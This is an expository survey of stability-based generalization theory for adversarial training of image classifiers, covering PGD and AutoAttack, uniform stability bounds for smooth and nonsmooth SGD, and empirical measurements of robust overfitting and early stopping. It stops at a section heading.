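# Algorithmic stability analyses of adversarial training and robust overfitting

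## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and uniform stability

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, resistant to adversarial examples. These are inputs altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets them wrong. Adversarial training attacks each training image and fits the network to the altered version, whereas ordinary training uses the original images. Late in adversarial training, the network keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked images it has never seen. This is called robust overfitting, and ordinary training of deep networks rarely shows a similar effect.

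Since 2021, several groups have tried to explain robust overfitting using algorithmic stability, an idea from statistical learning theory. A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes what it learns, and a stable algorithm does about as well on new data as on its training data. For an algorithm that runs in steps, one can also calculate how much stability it loses as the steps add up, so stability is a natural candidate for explaining a problem that appears only after long training.

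### The adversarial loss and how training lowers it

Let θ stand for the network's parameters, z = (x, y) for an example made of an input x and its correct label y, and g(θ, z) for the standard loss. The usual choice of g is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The adversarial loss h is the largest standard loss that an attacker can cause by moving the input a distance of at most ε, the perturbation budget:

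h(θ, z) = max g(θ, z′) over all z′ = (x′, y) with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The label stays the same. Distance is usually measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change in any single coordinate. Colour values in a digital image are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the common budget ε = 8/255 (with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1) lets the attacker shift every value at once by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes used in much of this literature, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values.

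Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed training as a min-max problem: choose θ to minimize the expected value of h. The appeal of this framing is the guarantee it would give. If h is small at some example, then no permitted perturbation of that example does much harm, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. Unfortunately nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, because g as a function of the input has many separate peaks. Mądry and his co-authors approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which climbs the loss in small steps. One step of the usual form, sign-PGD, is

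x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵏ⁾ + s · sign(∇ₓ g(θ, (x⁽ᵏ⁾, y))) ]

Here s is the attack's step size, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient coordinate. The projection Π moves any coordinate that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. On CIFAR-10 the attack started from a random point in that range and took 7 steps of 2 levels each, with ε set to 8 levels, so a colour value could move from its original level to the edge in 4 steps.

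As evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist.

A training step then has two parts. The algorithm picks a training example zᵢ and runs PGD at the current parameters θᵗ to get an attacked example zᵢ′. Then it takes an ordinary gradient step on the result, with training step size α:

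θᵗ⁺¹ = θᵗ − α ∇_θ g(θᵗ, zᵢ′)

(In practice it averages the gradient over a batch of perhaps 128 examples.) This formula treats zᵢ′ as a constant, although the attack that produced it depends on θᵗ. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for continuously differentiable losses, because it shows that the gradient at an exact maximizer gives a descent direction for h. These conditions fail in practice because real networks contain kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximizers. Mądry and his co-authors acknowledged this and relied on the observation that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily anyway. The attack's dependence on the parameters matters when comparing two training runs, because the attack will change the same image differently for two networks with slightly different parameters.

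### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A weak attack misses adversarial examples that a stronger one would find, so any measured value is an upper limit on the network's true robustness. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and his co-authors classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε. It fell to 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and to 45.8% under 20.

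Even many-step PGD can overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network looks more robust than it is.

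Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. One of these replaces cross-entropy with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The other two are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and Square Attack, which searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. For all but one of 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models, and the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9% to 26.9%.

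Plain adversarial training held up fairly well in this comparison. The robust accuracy of a model trained by the method of Mądry and his co-authors fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the strongest defences were variants of adversarial training. PGD is therefore acceptable for tracking an adversarially trained network over time, though it overestimates robust accuracy by a few points. It is poorly suited to judging a new remedy for robust overfitting, because the remedy may change how easily gradients flow without changing robustness.

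### Risk, the generalization gap and robust overfitting

Suppose the training set S = (z₁, …, zₙ) consists of n independent draws from an unknown distribution D. The population risk is the expected adversarial loss on a new example, and the empirical risk is the average over the training set:

R_D(θ) = E[h(θ, z)] for z drawn from D

R_S(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(θ, zᵢ)

The robust generalization gap is R_D(θ) − R_S(θ). Training can only lower R_S directly, and the purpose of the exercise is a low R_D.

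To see how the two relate, let θ̂ be the parameters that the algorithm returns, θ* the best possible parameters for the population, and θ̄ the best for the training set. The excess risk R_D(θ̂) − R_D(θ*) measures how far the algorithm falls short of the best possible result. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, split it into four pieces by adding and subtracting terms:

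R_D(θ̂) − R_D(θ*) = [R_D(θ̂) − R_S(θ̂)] + [R_S(θ̂) − R_S(θ̄)] + [R_S(θ̄) − R_S(θ*)] + [R_S(θ*) − R_D(θ*)]

The last bracket averages to zero over random training sets because θ* does not depend on the sample. The bracket before it is never positive because θ̄ minimizes the training risk. The expected excess risk is therefore at most the expected sum of the generalization error R_D(θ̂) − R_S(θ̂) and the optimization error R_S(θ̂) − R_S(θ̄). More training normally reduces the optimization error, but whether it helps overall depends on how the generalization error changes.

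In adversarial training, the growth in generalization error eventually outweighs the fall in training error, so test error rises. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) named this robust overfitting and showed its typical course. The paper trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and a step size that drops tenfold at epochs 100 and 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Nothing looks unusual for the first 100 epochs. Just after the first drop, the error on attacked test images reaches its lowest point, 43.2%. It then climbs to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images continues to fall. Papers on robust overfitting therefore report both the best checkpoint, saved when robust test accuracy peaked, and the last checkpoint.

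Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, which Wong, Rice and Kolter described in *Fast is better than free* (2020). In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained with only a single-step attack adapts to that weak attack, so its accuracy under PGD can suddenly fall to 0%, even on the training images. In robust overfitting, accuracy under the same attack used in training falls on test data but not on the training set.

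### Uniform stability and argument stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the notions of stability on which this line of theory rests. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, adapted the central one, uniform stability, to algorithms that make random choices, such as the order in which gradient descent visits the training examples. With the adversarial loss in place of the standard one, their definition reads as follows. A randomized algorithm A, which turns a training set S into parameters A(S), is κ-uniformly stable if

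E_A[ h(A(S), z) − h(A(S′), z) ] ≤ κ

for every example z and every pair of training sets S and S′ of size n that differ in one example. The expectation covers only the algorithm's own randomness.

Argument stability concerns the distance δ(S, S′) = ‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ between the parameters learned from the two training sets. If an algorithm returns the average of n numbers between 0 and 1, replacing one number moves the result by at most 1/n, so δ ≤ 1/n. Stability controls only the generalization part of the excess risk, so an algorithm can be perfectly stable but useless. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data has δ = 0.

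A bound on δ gives a bound on κ as soon as the loss is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the change in θ. If the standard loss g has this property at every input, h inherits it. Take two parameter vectors θ₁ and θ₂, and let z′ be the worst-case input for θ₁. Then

h(θ₁, z) = g(θ₁, z′) ≤ g(θ₂, z′) + L‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ ≤ h(θ₂, z) + L‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

and the same argument works with θ₁ and θ₂ exchanged. An algorithm is therefore κ-uniformly stable with κ equal to L times the largest expected δ, where the two runs share their random choices. Most of the proofs in this field consist of bounding δ.

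### Why stability bounds the gap

The central theorem is that a κ-uniformly stable algorithm has an expected generalization gap of at most κ. Hardt and colleagues proved it by swapping one training example for a fresh one.

Draw the training set S = (z₁, …, zₙ) and, independently, n fresh examples v₁, …, vₙ from the same distribution. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set with zᵢ replaced by vᵢ. Because A(S) has never met vᵢ, the loss on vᵢ is an honest measure of performance on new data:

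E[R_D(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[h(A(S), vᵢ)]

The training risk is the average of E[h(A(S), zᵢ)], where zᵢ belongs to the set that A learned from. But zᵢ and vᵢ come from the same distribution, so exchanging their names leaves the expectation unchanged. After the exchange the algorithm trains on S⁽ⁱ⁾, and the loss falls on vᵢ, which S⁽ⁱ⁾ contains:

E[R_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[h(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), vᵢ)]

Subtracting one line from the other gives

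E[R_D(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[h(A(S), vᵢ) − h(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), vᵢ)]

Each term on the right-hand side compares models trained on two datasets that differ in one example, evaluated at the same point. Uniform stability bounds the absolute value of each term by κ, so the absolute value of their average is also at most κ.

The argument holds for any h, provided that training and testing use the same one, so it applies unchanged to attacked inputs. The last display is an exact equality, and all the slack in the bound comes from replacing the average effect of a swap with the worst effect over every pair of training sets and every test point. A small κ therefore guarantees a small gap, but a large κ does not prove a large one, so a bound that grows during training is only suggestive evidence about why robust overfitting happens. The theorem also covers the loss, whereas the published experimental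 curves mostly show accuracy.

### Why not VC dimension or Rademacher complexity?

The older route to generalization bounds measures the richness of the class of functions that the algorithm chooses from. VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random noise on the actual sample:

Rad_S(F) = (1/n) E_σ[ sup over f in F of Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

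where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin. The standard theorem, which *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) restates in an appendix, holds with probability at least 1 − δ₀ for every f in the class at once:

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + Rad_S(F) + 3√( log(2/δ₀) / (2n) )

with R the population error and R̂ the training error. "Every f" is what makes the theorem strong, and it is also the difficulty here. The network at epoch 100 and the network at epoch 200 belong to the same class, so the bound on their gap is the same number, while the observed gap is much larger at epoch 200. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, made the corresponding point about methods: a bound that does not depend on the algorithm cannot separate a good training algorithm from a bad one.

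Class-based analysis helps explain the size of the robust gap. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, proved for linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attack that the complexity of the adversarial problem is never below that of the standard one, and that it grows with the input dimension unless the weights have a bounded ℓ1 norm. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) put the gap at about 20 points (roughly 80% robust accuracy in training against 60% on test data), even in work that had reduced the overfitting. A class-based bound could also reflect training time if the class were allowed to grow with the norm of the weights during training. But the bound would then need a separate account of how the norm grows, and the training procedure would enter only through that account.

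A stability analysis compares two training runs on nearly identical training sets and adds up how far each step can push them apart. The resulting bound therefore depends on the number of steps T, the step size α and the sample size n. For smooth convex losses, the bound of Hardt and his co-authors grows with the sum of the step sizes and shrinks as n increases. The adversarial loss h is not smooth, however, because the worst-case input can jump from one place to another as θ changes, which makes the gradient of h jump too. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, proved that gradient descent can be inherently less stable on nonsmooth losses than on smooth ones.

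## Stability of gradient descent on smooth and nonsmooth losses, 2002–2020

Bousquet and Elisseeff applied uniform stability to methods that minimize the training loss plus a penalty on large parameters, such as support vector machines and ridge regression. They called an algorithm stable when its κ falls in proportion to 1/n. A short calculation shows why the penalty has this effect. Suppose the loss g is L-Lipschitz and convex in θ, meaning that its graph never dips below any of its tangent planes. The algorithm returns the exact minimizer of

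(1/n) Σᵢ g(θ, zᵢ) + (μ/2)‖θ‖²

for some μ > 0. Call the minimizers for the two neighbouring training sets θ̂ and θ̂′. The gradient of the first objective is zero at θ̂. At θ̂′ the gradient of the second objective is zero, and the two objectives differ in one term out of n, so the gradient of the first objective at θ̂′ has length at most 2L/n. Because of the penalty, the gradient must change by at least μ times the distance between any two points. Therefore μ‖θ̂ − θ̂′‖ ≤ 2L/n, which gives

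‖θ̂ − θ̂′‖ ≤ 2L/(μn) and κ ≤ 2L²/(μn)

The function g can have kinks here, because a subgradient (the slope of any plane that touches the graph from below) can replace the gradient wherever the gradient does not exist.

The calculation covers only the exact minimizer, which training a neural network never reaches, and it does not account for training time. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the definitions to algorithms that make random choices. Hardt and colleagues then used stability to analyze an algorithm step by step, whether or not it reaches a minimum.

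### Smooth convex losses

Their subject was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which picks one training example at random and takes a gradient step on it. Run SGD on S and on S′ with the same random choices and the same starting point. Let θ and φ be the current parameters of the two runs and δ = ‖θ − φ‖. Most of the time both runs draw an example that the two sets share, and the new distance δ⁺ satisfies

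(δ⁺)² = δ² − 2α⟨∇g(θ) − ∇g(φ), θ − φ⟩ + α²‖∇g(θ) − ∇g(φ)‖²

After a gradient step of size α on g, the squared distance between two runs at θ and φ is ‖θ − φ‖² − 2α⟨∇g(θ) − ∇g(φ), θ − φ⟩ + α²‖∇g(θ) − ∇g(φ)‖². The last term increases the distance, and when g is convex the middle term reduces it. If g is also β-smooth (its gradient changes by at most β times the change in θ), the inner product is at least ‖∇g(θ) − ∇g(φ)‖²/β, so the last two terms sum to at most −α(2/β − α)‖∇g(θ) − ∇g(φ)‖². This is never positive when α ≤ 2/β, so the step is non-expansive, meaning it never moves the runs farther apart.

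With probability 1/n, SGD draws the example on which the sets differ. Each run then moves by at most αL, in a direction of its own, so the distance grows by at most 2αL. Averaging over the draw gives

E[δ_{t+1}] ≤ E[δ_t] + 2αL/n

and adding up T steps from δ₀ = 0 gives

E[δ_T] ≤ 2LαT/n, so κ ≤ 2L²αT/n

After K epochs, T = Kn and the bound on the distance is 2LαK. So for a fixed number of epochs, more data tightens the guarantee only if the step size α shrinks as n grows, typically like 1/√n.

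Hardt and his co-authors added this to the standard bound on the optimization error, B²/(2αT) + αL²/2, where B is the distance from the starting point to the minimizer. Returning the average of the parameters along the path halves the stability term, to L²αT/n. With the best choice of α for each T, the sum is

(BL/√n) · √((n + 2T)/T)

For one pass over the data this guarantee is √3·BL/√n, and it falls towards √2·BL/√n as T grows. Long training with a suitably small step size therefore does not weaken the guarantee on a smooth convex problem. If the loss is strongly convex, as it is after adding the penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² to a convex loss, every shared step shrinks the distance. For α ≤ 1/β the stability bound is then 2L²/(μn), however long training lasts.

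### Smooth nonconvex losses

Neural networks have nonconvex losses, for which the inner product above can be negative. Smoothness alone guarantees only that each step multiplies the distance by at most 1 + αβ, and these factors compound. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, a hundred steps could enlarge a difference about 14,000 times.

Hardt and colleagues controlled the growth with two devices. They required step sizes that never increase and satisfy α_t ≤ c/t for some constant c. They also used the fact that SGD usually runs for a while before it meets the differing example, and until then the two runs are identical. The chance of meeting it within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. By the time the runs separate, the steps have become small, and the compounded factor is only about (T/t₀)^(βc). For a loss with values between 0 and 1,

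κ ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(β(n − 1))) · (T/t₀)^(βc)

and choosing t₀ to make the right-hand side small gives a bound of order

κ ≲ T^(βc/(βc+1)) / n

leaving out constants that depend on β, c and L. How useful this is depends heavily on βc. Take n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and T = 10 million, which is 200 epochs of one example at a time. If βc = 1, the expression is about 0.06. If βc = 9, it is about 40, and a bound of 40 on a loss that never exceeds 1 is worthless.

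The step-size condition is also far from practice. Steps of c/t add up to roughly c times the logarithm of T, so over those 10 million steps the parameters can move a total distance of only about 17cL. Rice and her colleagues kept the step size constant for the first 100 epochs of the run that showed robust overfitting. For constant steps, the nonconvex argument gives a bound that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

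Real networks turned out to be much more stable than the nonconvex bound implies. Hardt and his co-authors trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 and other datasets, using the same random seed but replacing one training example in the second run, and recorded the distance between their parameters. This distance grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. It tended to rise with the generalization gap, and halving the step size roughly halved the gap. Parameter distance therefore seems sensible to measure in ordinary training.

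### What a kink does to the argument

The convex argument needs a finite β. A simple loss without one is |x|, where x is a single parameter. Its slope is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right, so the gradient can change by 2 over an arbitrarily short distance.

Suppose one run is at u and the other at −u, a distance of 2u apart. If both take a step of size α > u on this same loss, the first moves to u − α and the second to α − u. They are now 2α − 2u apart, which is more than 2u when α > 2u. With α = 0.1 and u = 0.001, the distance grows from 0.002 to 0.198, even though neither run has drawn a differing example. On smooth convex losses the distance can grow only when SGD draws the one example in n that was replaced, but on nonsmooth losses it can grow at any step.

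The damage has a limit, however. In this example the next step carries the runs straight back to −u and u, because convexity still makes the inner product in the expansion nonnegative. What remains is the squared length of the difference between two subgradients, at most 4L², multiplied by α². A step on a shared example therefore gives

(δ⁺)² ≤ δ² + 4α²L²

The squared distance grows by a fixed amount per step, so the distance itself grows like 2Lα√T. Bassily and colleagues included the steps on the differing example and obtained, for SGD with a constant step size,

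E[δ_T] ≤ 2Lα√T + 4LαT/n

Nearly the same bound holds for full-batch gradient descent and for SGD that cycles through the data in a fixed order. In every case the distance also cannot exceed the diameter of the region the parameters are confined to.

The first term does not contain n. It is the larger of the two when T is less than about n², or about n epochs, which covers any training run in practice. In the earlier example of 50,000 training examples and 200 epochs, the smooth bound on the distance is 400Lα and the nonsmooth bound is about 7,100Lα, roughly 18 times as large. This gap is why the kinks of the adversarial loss matter so much to the theory of adversarial training.

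### The matching lower bound

An upper bound may simply be loose, so Bassily and colleagues built a problem on which the distance really does grow this fast. It has two kinds of example. The loss on an ordinary example is

max{0, x₁ − ν, …, x_D − ν}

with a tiny ν > 0, where x₁, …, x_D are parameters. The loss on a special example is −(x₁ + … + x_D)/K, with K very large. The training set S contains one special example, and S′ contains none. Both runs start at the origin.

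The run on S′ never leaves the origin, because the maximum there is 0 and so is its gradient. The run on S also stays at the origin until it draws the special example. That step moves every coordinate up by α/K, just enough to lift all of them above ν. All D coordinates are now tied for the maximum, and the subgradient method may pick any of them. If it picks the first, the next step on an ordinary example pushes x₁ down by α, below the threshold, and leaves the others tied. Later steps on ordinary examples push down x₂, then x₃, and so on. These pushes are at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras the run on S is about α√k from the origin after k pushes, and therefore about α√k from the run on S′.

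For SGD with replacement, this gives an expected distance of at least a constant times

min{1, T/n} · α√T + αT/n

(capped at a constant). The factor T/n is there because a run shorter than one epoch may never draw the special example.

The construction assumes a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, parameters that stay in a ball of radius 1, and a constant step size. The dimension must be at least the smaller of T and 1/α², so that there is always a new direction to move in, but large networks easily meet this condition. Two other conditions are more restrictive. Both runs must start exactly at the origin, next to the kinks, and the designer of the problem must also decide how to break ties. Bassily and his co-authors acknowledged that the construction fails from a random starting point, and left open whether randomly started SGD is unstable on some other problem. The lower bound proves that the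 general upper bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, but it does not show that any particular network trains this unstably.

With the usual step size of order 1/√n and T = n, the term α√T in the upper bound is a constant, so the bound gives no useful guarantee on the generalization gap. Bassily and his co-authors avoided this by using much smaller steps and training for much longer. To reach an excess risk of order 1/√n, the best possible rate, the step sizes must add up to at least order √n for optimization, and the square root of the sum of their squares must be at most order 1/√n for stability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T step sizes is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares, so T must be at least of order n². Taking T = n² and α of order n^(−3/2) achieves this rate, but it requires n epochs, or 50,000 epochs for 50,000 examples.

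*Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) also relaxed the smoothness assumption and covered losses such as the hinge loss used in support vector machines. It used a weaker, averaged notion of stability, and it too recovered optimal rates by using extra computation to improve stability.

### One pass can generalize without stability

The much older online-to-batch argument gives the same rate for a single pass over the data with steps of order 1/√n, without assuming smoothness. It bounds the population risk directly instead of bounding the training risk and the generalization gap separately.

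In the first pass, SGD uses each example once. The parameters θᵗ depend only on the examples seen before step t, so the next example zₜ is new to them, and its expected loss at θᵗ is exactly the population risk R(θᵗ), here for the loss g. Let θ* minimize R, and let sₜ be the subgradient used at step t. Then

‖θᵗ⁺¹ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θᵗ − θ*‖² − 2α⟨sₜ, θᵗ − θ*⟩ + α²L²

Convexity makes the inner product at least g(θᵗ, zₜ) − g(θ*, zₜ), whose expectation is E[R(θᵗ)] − R(θ*). Rearrange, add up n steps so that the squared distances cancel in pairs, and divide by 2αn. The average excess risk along the path is at most

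B²/(2αn) + αL²/2

where B is now the distance from the starting point to θ*. For α = B/(L√n) this equals BL/√n, and by convexity the average of the parameters does at least as well.

The stability bound is vacuous for this step size and number of steps. On Bassily's construction, running one-pass SGD with this step size on two datasets that differ in one example gives outputs that are a constant expected distance apart. SGD's expected population risk is still within order 1/√n of the best possible, so a lack of uniform stability does not imply poor test performance.

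Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) showed in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD can be unstable even on average. They constructed a convex problem on which one pass of SGD, with the standard step size, reaches a population risk within order 1/√n of the best while the generalization gap stays above a fixed constant. The gap equals the average effect of swapping one example, so SGD is not stable on this problem under any averaged notion of stability.

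In this construction, each example is a long string of zeros and ones, mostly zeros, and the loss is high when the parameters θ are large at positions where the example has a one. Further terms in the loss record past examples in spare coordinates of θ. At each step, the subgradient can then point to a position where every earlier example happens to have a one. SGD moves in that direction, which raises the loss on the examples it has already used. Later examples almost certainly have zeros at that position, so no later step reverses the increase. A new test example has mostly zeros at all these positions, so its loss is barely affected. The original construction needed a dimension exponential in n to ensure that enough such positions exist.

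In this problem, the loss is higher on the training data than on new data, the opposite of robust overfitting. Koren and his co-authors proved that a large gap can arise only in this direction for one-pass SGD when every individual loss is convex. The proof uses the stability of the penalized minimizer in regularized learning, which implies that even the best fit to the training set has a training loss at most order 1/√n below that of the population minimizer, on average. If the losses are convex only on average over the distribution, the training loss can instead be far below the test loss, as in robust overfitting.

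They also studied SGD that draws n examples with replacement, so some examples repeat. This version can also be unstable, but with a suitable weighted average of the parameters, its excess risk is at most 10LB/√n, where B is the diameter of the parameter region.

### From the second pass onward

The online-to-batch argument breaks down as soon as SGD returns to an example, because θᵗ already depends on it. Until recently nobody knew how much worse things could get. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that one additional pass can be enough to ruin the result. With a step size of order 1/√n, which is optimal for one pass, the excess population risk can be a constant at the end of the second. In general, from that point on, the worst-case excess risk is of order

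1/(αT) + α√T

for problems with bounded parameters and a bounded loss. The second term is the one that Bassily and his co-authors found in the parameter distance. In the first pass the stability bound is useless and online-to-batch explains the good performance. From the end of the second pass, stability gives the correct worst-case rate.

The lower bound rests on memorization. During the first pass the parameters encode the training set, and in later passes the subgradients depend on that record and move the parameters towards a point that fits the training data but has high population risk. The construction works in a dimension proportional to n, whatever order SGD visits the examples in. A small enough step size avoids the high population risk. The step size that gives the best rate is of order T^(−3/4), with an excess risk of order T^(−1/4), so it takes about n² steps to match the one-pass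 rate of 1/√n again.

Smoothness may not fully prevent overfitting. In *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023) proved lower bounds on the excess risk for smooth convex losses, which suggest that existing stability analyses have the correct dependence on α and T. Vansover-Hager and colleagues objected that this setting allows unbounded losses, which in general make a problem impossible to learn, and they regard the smooth multi-pass case with bounded losses as open.

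Robust overfitting resembles the multi-pass result more than the one-pass result, since it involves repeated visits to the same examples and a training loss below the test loss. But in the convex construction the damage is complete after two epochs, whereas Rice and her colleagues saw robust overfitting only after the first drop in the step size. That drop cuts α by a factor of ten while T grows slowly, so α√T becomes much smaller just before the test error starts to rise.

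## Robust overfitting measured, and the remedies that worked, 2020–2021

Rice and colleagues looked for robust overfitting in eight training runs, including the CIFAR-10 run described earlier. The four image datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), SVHN (photographed house-number digits) and ImageNet (a far larger collection with 1,000 classes). On each dataset, they trained one network against ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the largest coordinate of the perturbation, and one against ℓ2 attacks, which limit its Euclidean length.

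Most runs used ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. The ℓ∞ run on CIFAR-10 used WRN-28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the usual width, and the ImageNet runs used 50-layer networks. On the three smaller datasets, the learning rate started at 0.1 (0.01 for SVHN) and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The attack in these runs took 10 steps. For ImageNet, the researchers continued training robust models that another group had published.

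The table gives the share of attacked test images that each network got wrong. "Best" is the lowest error at any epoch, and "last" is the average over the final five epochs.

| Dataset | Attack | Best (%) | Last (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
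| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

Every network performed worse at the end of training than at its best checkpoint. The ImageNet figures are the least reliable, because the error fluctuated so much that the final ℓ∞ value has a standard deviation of almost 9 points. The paper also gives three different radii for the ImageNet ℓ2 attack (76/255, 128/255 and 3).

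Accuracy on unaltered images often kept improving while robust accuracy fell. In the ℓ∞ run on CIFAR-10, clean test error fell from 13.9% at the best robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end of training, while robust error rose by 8.2 points. Clean test error alone would not have revealed the overfitting.

### When the fall begins

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the robust error starts to rise soon after the first drop in the step size. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same schedule and found its best checkpoint at epoch 103, three epochs after the drop.

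The timing differed in other runs. On SVHN the error began to rise before any drop in step size, as early as epoch 9 in the ℓ2 run. Rice and colleagues attributed this to the lower starting step size, which may already have been below the level at which robust overfitting sets in. On ImageNet, the ℓ∞ network deteriorated gradually at a constant step size of 0.001, whereas the ℓ2 network changed little until the step size fell to that value. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a WRN-28-10 with drops at the same two epochs, but it peaked shortly after the second. These runs suggest that robust overfitting depends more on training for a while with a small step size than on the sudden drop itself.

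Changing the learning-rate schedule did not help much. Rice and her co-authors tried four smoother alternatives on CIFAR-10: many small reductions over 500 epochs, a linear decline, a cosine-shaped decline, and a cycle that rises and then falls. All four still led to robust overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse than that of the schedule with sudden drops. Tuning the sudden drop helped slightly. With a ResNet-18, lowering the learning rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 after epoch 100 reduced the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%, but the error still rose afterwards.

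A short enough training schedule can avoid the rise in robust test error. With single-step FGSM training, a 50-epoch cycle ended at 53.2% robust error. A 200-epoch run reached about the same error (53.7%) at its best checkpoint but finished at 59.8%. The number of epochs has to be chosen well, because the network is undertrained if there are too few and robust overfitting returns if there are too many.

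Larger networks did not remove robust overfitting either. In standard training, test error often rises and then falls again as networks get larger. Researchers have used this pattern, called double descent, to explain why large networks overfit so little. Rice and her co-authors found the same pattern in robust error when they varied the width of a 28-layer network, but a gap between the best and last checkpoints remained at every width. In their widest network, twice as wide as WRN-28-10, robust error rose 7 points, from 41.8% at the best checkpoint to 48.8% at the last. Both errors were lower than those of WRN-28-10, which were 43.2% and 51.4%.

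### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep the best checkpoint from the run. The difficulty is identifying that checkpoint without using the test images. A researcher who attacks the test set after every epoch and reports the lowest error is selecting and evaluating the network on the same images, which biases the reported error downwards.

A validation set avoids this. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set, measured the network's robust error on attacked versions of them after each epoch, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest error. They used the test set only to score that checkpoint. Its robust test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

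With 1,000 images and an error near 47%, the validation error has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The validation set can still identify a good stopping point because robust overfitting raises robust error by several times that amount. It would be much less useful for choosing between two checkpoints that differ by half a point.

Early stopping has drawbacks. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) noted that the checkpoints with the best robust accuracy and the best clean accuracy often differ, so choosing one loses some of the other kind of accuracy. In the ℓ∞ runs on the three smaller datasets, this loss was at most 1.4 points of clean accuracy. Wu and his co-authors were concerned that early stopping gives up most of what the network could learn in later epochs, since at around epoch 100 their network classified only about 60% of attacked training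 images correctly, roughly 20 points lower than at epoch 200. They wanted a method that allows long training without the loss in test accuracy.

### TRADES and the effect of early stopping on past comparisons

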